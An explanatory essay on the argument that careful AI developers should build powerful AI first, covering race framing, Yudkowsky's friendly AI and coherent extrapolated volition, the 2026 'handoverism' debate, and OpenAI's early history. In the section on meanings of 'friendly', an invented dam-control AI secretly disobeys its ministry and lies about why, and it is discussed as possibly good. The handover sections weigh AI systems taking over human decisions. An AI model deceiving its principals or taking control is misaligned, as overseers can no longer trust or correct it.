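# The story of a race between careful and reckless AI developers, and its effect on public opinion and policy

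## What the story claims and the terms it uses

The careful-first argument is that somebody will build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) in any case, so the developers who take its dangers most seriously should build it first. People who make the argument usually use race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest with a finish line, winners and losers. The company most closely associated with the argument is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic makes the argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values it wants its models to have. The company thinks that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", the world is better off with safety-minded developers among the leaders than without them.

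Politicians, journalists and voters, most of whom have no stake in any AI company, now hear versions of this story too. It is an open question whether hearing it changes how dangerous they think AI is or which rules they want. A person can accept one part of the story and reject another, so it helps to separate the parts before trying to answer.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on AGI, defines AGI more strictly, as a system more intelligent and economically productive than any one human in all domains. Because definitions vary, two people can agree on what current systems can do but disagree about how close AGI is. Many worries about the move from AGI to superintelligence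 concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the difficulty with a chess analogy. A novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. People who supervise a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position, and may not notice in time if its goals conflict with theirs.

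A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its lead is how far ahead it is of the next developer, in capability or in time. A pause is unilateral if one developer or country stops work without a promise that others will stop, and coordinated if several stop together under an agreement. Much of the disagreement over the careful-first argument arises because people have different kinds of pause in mind.

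### Four claims

The argument contains three claims of fact and one recommendation:

- Somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one party does.
- Whoever builds it first gains outsized influence over what follows.
- Developers differ in how careful they are.
- The careful ones should therefore lead.

The usual reason for thinking powerful AI is inevitable is competition. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Musk as saying that competitors "will crush you" if you decline to race. On a narrow reading, the claim is only that no single company or country can stop AI by stopping its own work. That would be false if the field depended so heavily on one developer that its exit would halt the others or delay them for years. On a broad reading, the claim is that nobody could stop AI even by acting together. A coordinated pause that held would refute the broad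 claim, and so would a technical dead end, which Anthropic allowed for in 2023 when it wrote that progress might slow or halt. The narrow claim is enough for an argument against a unilateral pause but not against a coordinated one, and the two claims are easy to confuse.

Events in late 2026 bear on the broad reading but don't settle it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down when safeguards cannot keep pace, and Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* records support from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On November 30, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model (the long, expensive first stage of training) by at least six weeks, and he asked for limits in US federal law. The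 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists among the proposed limits a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The delay is short, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research went on. These events count against the idea that nobody can control the pace, though they don't show that anyone can prevent powerful AI. Pace may matter a good deal even to someone who believes that AI is coming regardless. Business Standard reports that Amodei thinks an extra year or two before the most dangerous capabilities arrive could substantially reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

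The claim about outsized influence also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the race is winner-take-all. The leader's AI speeds up the leader's research, a small lead grows into a large one, and eventually nobody can catch up. The strong form would be false if followers kept arriving a few months later with systems about as good. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam expects something like this. He argues that competition among several developers reduces the chance of a monopoly and that freely downloadable models reduce it further. In the weak form, which is closer to what Anthropic has written, commercial success lets the company study the most capable models and affect policy and industry norms. A place near the front would be enough for that. The weak form would be false if rivals and governments ignored what the company did and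 recommended, but so far that doesn't seem to be the case. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique posted under a username on the forum LessWrong, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The two forms call for different behaviour, since a company that only wants influence doesn't need to be first. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes Anthropic's drift from one to the other. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and quit in 2026. In this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. This is one former employee's reading of the company's history, informed by working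 there for the last two years of it.

"Careful" can describe a developer's attitude, behaviour or results, and a developer may do well on one and badly on another. Its staff may worry sincerely about the dangers, it may spend more money and time on safety than its rivals, or its models may in fact be safer. If competitive pressure pushed all developers into much the same conduct whatever their staff believed, the claim that they differ would be false in the sense that matters for the argument. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, came close to saying this when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon did see a difference in attitude. In the statement that the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in *Kan donduran Aİ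 itirafi*, he said that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well and had concluded that they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, also argues that employees and applicants should treat Anthropic more like a normal frontier developer than like an organisation that puts its safety mission first. CA23, by contrast, considers Anthropic's models plainly better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday use, which is a difference in results, though a limited one.

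A further difficulty is that developers judge their rivals themselves, and a developer that wants to justify racing has a reason to think badly of them. Zarkesh argues that the more charitably Anthropic's staff viewed their competitors, the harder it became to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds. The same would apply to any company that regarded itself as the careful one, and more than one company can believe that at once.

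The three factual claims are not enough to support the recommendation, which also requires that the careful developer's participation do more good than harm. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) describes how supporters expect this to work if the world fails to agree on a global pause. The careful companies get ahead, then stop for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival allows, so a six-month lead gives them six months. They use that time to do alignment research with very advanced systems, and release a superintelligence just before the rival would have. CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even one month for this. If that is right, the plan would achieve very little, however well-intentioned the leader is.

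The recommendation would also be wrong if joining the race made the race worse. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has made it worse by pushing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers who trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (a practice known as distillation), and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. Zarkesh adds that the company's distrust of competitors and of China has hampered cooperation. These claims are hard to test because nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic. To answer the objection, a defender of the recommendation has to estimate how much time everyone loses because the careful developer is in the race, and how much safety its presence adds.

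### Three contests

Public talk about "the AI race" runs together contests between companies, between countries and between machines.

The contest between companies is largely commercial. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance ahead of share listings that could each raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, an article from The Conversation published in Homeland Security News Wire. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. The contest between countries is mainly between the United States and China. For example, The Conversation article says President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

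In the contest between machines, a friendly AI (Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI designed to have good effects on humanity) competes with an unfriendly one. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* summarises a proposal about this contest by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak wants people to use monitoring and control to keep aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones, so that the misaligned ones never become capable enough to endanger the world.

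Winning one of these contests does not mean winning the others. A careful company could win the market and still build a machine that pursues the wrong goals, since care does not guarantee that alignment research succeeds. The least careful American company could be the one that keeps the United States ahead of China. Yet the three contests are easy to confuse in ordinary argument. In Conn's 2017 article, Musk speaks of companies that must race, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns of secrecy in "countries or corporations", and the article ends with Chinese firms trying to catch up with American and European ones. A reader who starts by worrying about corner-cutting in business can end up thinking about national rivalry, where the obvious remedies are different. Companies in one country can accept a common regulator, but the United States and China would need a treaty and a way for each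 to check that the other kept to it.

### Framing, risk and policy

A framing effect is a change in stated opinion that comes from how somebody describes an issue. Equivalence framing presents the same facts in different words. For example, shoppers tend to think better of minced beef labelled "90% lean" than of the same beef labelled "10% fat". Emphasis framing stresses some aspects of an issue over others. If one label mentions the protein in the beef and another mentions the methane from the cattle, they may both be accurate, but they give shoppers different things to think about.

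With AI, "a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe" and "a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding one" would be an equivalence pair, because both describe the same odds. Race framing mostly works through emphasis. A speaker who says that America must beat China to AGI stresses rivalry and leaves accidents, jobs or the option of a treaty in the background. Campaigners against AI also choose what to emphasize. *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, a commentary hostile to such campaigns, gives a second-hand account of a large study in which a UK group tested messages designed to raise alarm and found that warnings of human extinction largely failed.

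The two kinds of framing should be interpreted differently. Shoppers who rate "90% lean" above "10% fat" are responding to wording alone, which can fairly be called an error. Someone who changes their mind about regulation after hearing about China may have learned or remembered something relevant, and whether the change is reasonable depends on whether the claim about China is true.

Race framing could affect risk perception (how likely and how serious people judge a danger to be), policy support (whether they say they favour a given rule, ban, subsidy or treaty), or both, and the two need not move together. As an invented example, suppose a voter thinks that AI will cause a catastrophe with probability 10% if a careful developer wins the race and 30% if a careless one does. The careful developer has an even chance of winning if it races and no chance if it stops alone. Racing then carries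 a risk of 20% and stopping alone 30%, so the voter wants the careful developer to race. If the voter's estimates of both dangers double, the risks become 40% and 60%. The voter now sees twice the danger but favours racing more strongly, because it lowers the risk by 20 percentage points instead of 10.

Suppose the voter can also support a coordinated pause, which would cut the original risk to 5% if it held. If it collapsed, the careless developer would win and the risk would be 30%. With a probability *p* that the pause holds, the risk is 5*p* + 30(1 − *p*) percent, which is lower than the 20% from racing whenever *p* is above 0.4. Doubling all the dangers does not change that threshold, so the voter's choice depends on how far they trust other people to keep an agreement, not on how alarmed they are about AI in general. The example leaves out the benefits of AI and assumes that extra worry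 raises every danger in proportion. If worry instead led the voter to think a careful winner was just as dangerous as a careless one, they would no longer have a reason to race.

Both patterns occur in practice. Anthropic calls AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and builds it anyway, which it calls a "calculated bet". Naam, by contrast, ties his policy to the level of risk. He favours broad access to AI, but says he would reconsider if he really believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Support for regulation can also rise without fear of catastrophe, for instance among people who want to protect jobs or children.

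Each kind of evidence on these questions has limits. A company's documents show what the company said and when, but not whether its leaders believed it or whether the public noticed. A formal model of a race shows what follows from its assumptions, and is only as informative about real companies as those assumptions are accurate. Polls record how people answer a particular question at a particular time. If people who accept the race story also oppose a pause, a poll cannot show whether the story persuaded them or whether they liked it because they already opposed a pause. Researchers can test whether the story persuades people by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions and comparing their answers. But these experiments usually measure the change within minutes, and it may not last until an election.

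## What "friendly" AI has meant, and to whom

The idea that the right AI has to arrive before the wrong one is older than OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. It owes most to Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013). He used "friendly" as a technical term, with a much more demanding meaning than it has in most of today's arguments.

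### Friendliness as a matter of goals

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applies the term "friendly" to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such a system is friendly if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. This doesn't depend on its manners, so a charming chatbot that persuades its users to hand over their savings is unfriendly. The term also doesn't imply any particular internal design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

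The definition is strictly about behaviour, but the book's subtitle refers to "benevolent goal architectures", and two of its ground rules explain why goals matter. Designers may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because these safeguards stop working as the system improves. They should also assume that nobody can restrain it by force. If people can't rely on limited intelligence, false beliefs or force, the system will keep behaving well only if that is its goal.

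Sceptics of the time often told a story in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into a computer to do so, killing everyone. Yudkowsky answers that the story is frightening because everyone who hears it recognises the outcome as unfriendly. People already have the judgement that the imaginary AI lacks, and an AI that fully understood that judgement might need no compromise between usefulness and safety. Understanding may not be enough, though, because an AI could understand what people want and still act against it, as a con artist does.

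Yudkowsky also imagines a planet whose people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct the cars there. This case is easy because the factions disagree only about a fact, so it gives little guidance where people want different things. The book suggests that a perfect friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if every one of its programmers was wrong about what that was. Such an AI needs some standard other than its instructions. One of Yudkowsky's quick summaries of friendliness was eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he warned that he meant it for human readers, not for a young AI.

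### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a more general standard, coherent extrapolated volition. Volition here means what people want, and extrapolating it means working out what they would want under better conditions. As an invented example, suppose that people in a marshy valley want to get rid of mosquitoes. The AI would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It starts with what people want now, which is to spray the marsh.
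2. It works out what they would want if they knew more. The spray would get into their wells, and most of them would drop the idea if they knew that.
3. It works out what they would want if they thought faster, and so could follow the consequences of draining the marsh, or of leaving it alone, much further than they have time to in life.
4. It allows for the kind of people they wish they were. One farmer favours draining the marsh because it would ruin a neighbour he hates. He would rather not be a man who acts on spite, so his spite no longer counts.
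5. It supposes that they had "grown up farther together", having lived, argued and learned alongside each other for much longer than they really have.
6. It compares the results and acts where these improved wishes converge.

Yudkowsky added that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. If the farmer's better self would still object to this sort of editing, that objection counts too. Separate systems could work out these wishes and act on them. An early "seed" AI could study human nature and then build the AI that people turned out to want.

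The proposal spares programmers from writing down a complete morality, and in principle it gives no faction's present opinions special weight. But it concerns the wishes of humankind, which doesn't settle what to do about infants, people not yet born, or animals. It also offers little guidance when wishes conflict. If half the valley would still want the marsh drained after any amount of reflection and half would want it kept, the AI has no common wish to act on, and doing nothing favors those who want the marsh kept. It is unclear how much agreement is enough, or whether people would reach the same conclusions if they learned the same facts in a different order.

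Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the journal *The New Atlantis*, objected that theories of friendly AI in general require people to agree on how to value different outcomes, and also require great power to predict them. Extrapolation is supposed to produce that agreement, but nobody knows whether it would. Also, only the AI can carry out the calculation, so people who disliked the result could not easily tell a correct account of their deeper wishes from a mistaken or dishonest one.

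### From building it first to building none

The Singularity Institute first aimed to speed up AI development. In the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) and a plus sign beside "selective support". The Institute expected the right project to produce a good outcome, and for a time it intended to run that project itself.

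Yudkowsky later lost this confidence. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he says he realised around the end of 2002 that he did not know how to build a friendly AI and had to stop and say so. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied in the comments that this was a risky strategy. Legg thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and that a small group that insisted on solving it beforehand, with fewer methods open to it than its rivals, was therefore unlikely to build AGI first or affect the future much.

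Yudkowsky answered that doing the right thing has to be part of an AI's whole design, so engineers can't add friendliness as a module once the AI is finished. He complained that other researchers pressed ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had found, and that they told him someone else would win if he delayed. He advised ignoring rivals and time pressure until you can see what the problem requires. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan ends well.

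Carl Shulman took a less absolute position in the same thread. He thought that cutting back on precautions could in principle be justified if it raised the chance of beating a more reckless rival by enough, but that this reasoning was liable to go wrong when people applied it in a biased way. This is nearly the same as the careful-first argument and its main weakness, stated eighteen years before the present dispute.

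The Institute gradually moved away from building AI. From 2005 it concentrated on identifying and managing the risks of AI, and in January 2024 it announced a shift in priorities to policy and public communication. Yudkowsky and the Institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The Institute, which had once marked regulation as a negative, now wants an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people until researchers understand such systems far better.

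Yudkowsky had already written in 2001 that failure could have arbitrarily large negative consequences. His view of the stakes stayed the same, but he came to think that friendly AI would be harder to build. If your own project would probably produce an unfriendly AI too, you gain almost nothing by winning the race.

### Three disputes about the early plan

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build AGI, had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. By 2010 he had broken with the Institute over what he called its "Scary Idea", which he summarized as the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Goertzel did not think the Institute had given a proper argument for this. He expected people to raise and teach an AGI rather than pick one at random from all possible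 minds, and he expected a good theory of AI safety to come out of experiments with early systems.

In the forum discussion that followed, one critic complained that the Scary Idea singles out one possible outcome without evidence for it. A defender replied that the idea is only that a superintelligence is more likely to pursue something other than specifically human values, so the people singling out one outcome are those who expect it to pursue human values. Another commenter objected that Goertzel's summary makes a stronger claim, since an AI that fails to pursue exactly what humans value is very different from one that ends the human race. This commenter doubted that humanity is so fragile that it can survive only "under the care of a god". The defender conceded that the reply had covered only one aspect of what Goertzel meant. The first critic also pointed out that the more thought a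 group gives to friendliness, the likelier its AI is to be friendly, but the less likely its AI is to be the one that matters. Nobody had a good estimate of the size of either effect, and that is still broadly true.

Colin Allen, a philosopher who works on machine ethics, made a different complaint in his reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The chapter warns against choosing the wrong target for an AI (philosophical failure) and against assuming that a system will work outside the conditions of its tests (technical failure). Allen could not fault this advice, but he compared it to a stockbroker telling clients to buy low and sell high. Engineers improve existing platforms through cycles of testing, and he wanted to know which platform to start from. Yudkowsky cited nothing later than 2004 and asked readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman AI without explaining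 how anyone would build one. Allen thought the route mattered because a system that reasons explicitly from rules may fail in different ways from one that learns from the bottom up, and an AI developed from self-driving cars may carry different risks from one developed from military robots.

Allen's point about the route has held up well, since developers did work from the bottom up, and most alignment work today concerns peculiarities of large neural networks that the early theory barely covered. His impatience with the warnings now seems less justified. The chapter retold an old and possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that failed to recognise tanks in photographs. Allen remarked that if the lesson was not to rely on backpropagation, the standard method of training such networks, it was nothing new. The whole industry now relies on backpropagation, and systems that behave well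 in tests and badly elsewhere are among its main worries.

Participants in a more recent forum exchange disagreed about whether needing a friendly AI first means racing to build one. One researcher said it plainly does, and that people should try to ban unfriendly AI at the same time. The researcher argued that governance only delays the danger, so the final solution has to be technical. An opponent replied that OpenAI had made this mistake when its mission to make sure AGI benefits everyone turned into a mission to be the ones who build it. The opponent added that the early MIRI, which kept its research secret and trusted nobody else with the job, had been heading the same way.

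The researcher and the opponent partly meant different things by racing. The researcher meant solving alignment as fast as possible, in cooperation with others, while the opponent meant beating other people. The researcher had also signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Someone can hurry toward a solution without minding who finds it, as medical researchers can with a vaccine. But an organisation that trusts only itself will find it hard to separate this kind of hurry from trying to beat others.

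### Four later meanings

Most people who now want something like friendly AI call it safe, aligned or responsible. They may mean any of four things.

They may mean that the AI does what its user asks. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, writes of aligning AIs with "their human principals", the people they act for, and doubts that the methods will be reliable in time. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal for managing rivalry between states, likewise treats loss of control partly as a problem of making AIs follow instructions. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz agrees that this research deserves perhaps ten times the present investment but says current methods won't work on a superintelligence. An obedient AI could also do harm if its user told it to.

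They may mean that the AI has good values of its own. The forum commenter Mitchell Porter works on how to give an AI values that would make it "human-friendly" even as an autonomous superintelligence. He insists that such a superintelligence would rule the world, whether or not it was kind. This meaning of "friendly" is the closest of the four to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

People who call an AI "friendly" may mean that the people who build it mean well. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes how Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 because, they say, they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI. Companies often make this kind of claim about themselves, and their products may or may not live up to it.

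People may also call an AI friendly when it serves a particular country or political side. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Supporters could see this as removing a political slant, and opponents as letting the government decide what counts as neutral. Companies also compete on neutrality. tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*, a Croatian news report, cites Anthropic's claim that Claude scored 94% for political even-handedness, matching or beating its competitors.

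The quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 concerned loyalty to a country, and specifically who decides what serving it involves. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Both sides wanted Claude to serve the United States, and Amodei said that February that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*.

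An AI system can easily be friendly in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a sincerely careful company sells a system to a country's water ministry to run a dam on a river that flows into a neighbouring country. In a drought, the ministry orders the system to hold back enough water to save the harvest, and the system predicts that this will leave villages across the border with nothing to drink. It could follow the order, or secretly release some water and blame the low reservoir on evaporation.

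| Is the system friendly if friendly means that... | It follows the order | It secretly releases water |
|---|---|---|
| it does what its user asks? | Yes | No |
| it has good values of its own? | No | Perhaps, though it lied |
| its builders mean well? | Yes | Yes |
| it serves the ministry's country? | Yes | No |

The villagers would reverse the answers in the last row. The answers about the builders are the same in both columns, so you can't tell from a company's good intentions what its system will do at the dam. This matters for the careful-first argument, which depends on the developer's good intentions leading to good behaviour by the machine. It also matters for public opinion, because two voters may both say that friendly AI must come first when one wants a decent machine and the other wants an American one.

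An AI system could also object openly and leave the decision to the ministry. People would stay in charge, but the villages would lose their water if the ministry insisted. Someone who finds that outcome intolerable has a reason to want the AI to decide.

### The handover dispute

The dispute over whether a well-meaning AI should have the power to decide became public in the autumn of 2026, under the name "handoverism". On October 22, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

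Ball explained the mechanism in *The Silent Consensus*, the version of the lecture that OpenAI published as his personal view. If a company's AI systems can do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can, even with AI's help, then human managers only slow the company down, and competition gives them a strong incentive to hand their decisions to the AI. If the same thing happens across the economy, people lose control of it without anyone deciding that they should.

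Others described an attitude more than a mechanism. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want humanity to live under a benevolent AI but saw no other way things could go, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Parekh (2026) credits the essay with explaining the new word and notes that the investor Bill Gurley brought it to a wider audience on November 16.

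On November 25 Mills reported for Axios that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, that once the cars are shown to save more lives, refusing to let them drive looks irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had recently opposed the idea of a handover, without naming Anthropic.

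Amodei called the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd". In a post quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose advocates have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often desirable. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed about the slogans (Constantin 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human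 free will’*).

It is hard to say how much of this to believe. The report of a consensus inside Anthropic rests on unnamed sources, and it appeared six days after the company's shares began trading, when its rivals had good reason to spread it and Amodei to deny it. Mowshowitz considers the denial consistent with all of Amodei's other public statements. He traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He also reports that Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the silent consensus. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) replies that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this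 is one writer's impression, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful but not sharp. Mills points to a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" about one possible future economy, in which AI systems hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Amodei suggested that the criteria could derive from human values, but the AI systems would still be deciding who gets what, which is a large part of governing. Running the dam is ambiguous in the same way, because it looks like a technical task until water is short and the operator has to decide who gets it.

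Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* also objects, arguing that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all. Anthropic has asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it gives Claude, but the company decides what to do with their answers. On this view, the handover of control that matters is from the public to the companies, and it has already happened.

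OpenAI's staff have not agreed on an alternative either. Boaz Barak, who works there, wants people to stay in control, but Mowshowitz notes that Barak's plan requires a cap on the rate of progress and that he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" remarked that a handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations that hand more of themselves over to AI keep succeeding. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticises Ball's remedies, which it says include limiting information about AI to a trusted few and possibly nationalising the industry. The magazine thinks this would end in a monopoly.

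Mowshowitz concludes that every plan he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is a handover or at least as bad as one. He thinks most companies dislike the idea of a handover but have nothing better to offer. If he is right, the denials may be sincere and still make little difference, because the competitive pressure Ball describes doesn't depend on anyone wanting the result.

### Many AIs or one good one

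The early friendly-AI plan and the handover debate both tend to assume a single dominant system, so the outcome depends on that system's character. Naam wants to avoid having a single dominant system. His position is part of a wider disagreement over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) calls this the defining question in the companies' competing proposals to Washington.

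Naam regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing family stories about a government that routinely lied. He suggests that people with that sort of background fear the concentration of AI more than its spread. He groups AI with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone rather than with nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI declared that printing could spread serious evils and that the Church therefore had to control the presses. Naam thinks the Pope was right to fear printing, but only for the Church's sake.

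Naam also does not expect a natural monopoly, because customers can easily switch from one language model to another and the models lack the network effects that helped lock people into operating systems. He argues that broad access gives defenders the tools to secure their own systems, and that different developers' AIs can check one another for faults. He admits that attackers adapt faster than defenders and that intrusions will probably get worse before they get better. But he points out that many current attacks come from people who have tricked closed commercial models into misbehaving, so keeping models closed does not guarantee safety.

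Having many AIs would protect well against the danger that a single system or its owner has bad values and nobody can overrule it. It would help less if the systems shared a flaw. Developers use similar methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so their models could fail in the same way at the same time, and one model might miss a fault in another because it has the same fault. Having many AIs would also not stop the process that Ball describes. Competition drives that process, and there would be plenty of competition among many rival AIs, so people could still lose control of the economy to them.

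Naam and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what a single system could do. Naam would reconsider if he thought one model could threaten extinction by itself. Yudkowsky has assumed since 2001 that an AI might improve far beyond the human level very quickly, and that other AIs might then have no chance to check it. The careful-first argument loses most of its urgency if Naam is right that followers stay close behind the leader, because it then matters much less which developer is ahead. If Yudkowsky is right about the speed, it matters enormously which system gets there first, but he no longer believes anyone knows how to build the right one.

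## How AI companies have presented themselves as the careful builder

Yudkowsky gave up on his plan to build a friendly AI before someone else built a dangerous one, but several people who shared his worries founded AI companies. They usually had a particular rival in mind, which they trusted less than themselves. That rival was Google in 2015 and is mostly China now, and the companies' promises have also changed.

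### "Someone other than Google"

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the researchers would get start-up-style pay, and the project would support regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. They and several researchers announced OpenAI that December.

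The email contains nearly all of the argument that a careful developer should build advanced AI first, but Altman gives no reason to think Google would be reckless. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders had worried about dangerous AI for years. Altman and Musk seem to have worried more about how much power Google would have. In June Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

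OpenAI's founding announcement promised to work for humanity as a whole, without needing to make money, and to encourage its researchers to publish. Within a month, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous developer could use published work to build something unsafe. Musk answered "Yup". The reasoning is respectable, but the announcement had not told the public that OpenAI might become less open.

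By September 2017, OpenAI's founders feared one another for the same reason they feared Google. Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company. Co-founders Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said he feared that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one, and that it would be a bad idea to give Musk the means to do the same. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he said OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to Google unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

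These emails became public largely because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit aim. He testified at the trial that he feared a "Terminator outcome", and he lost in May 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* He had launched his own AI company in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter calling for a pause.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

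OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, named no rival. It expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough.

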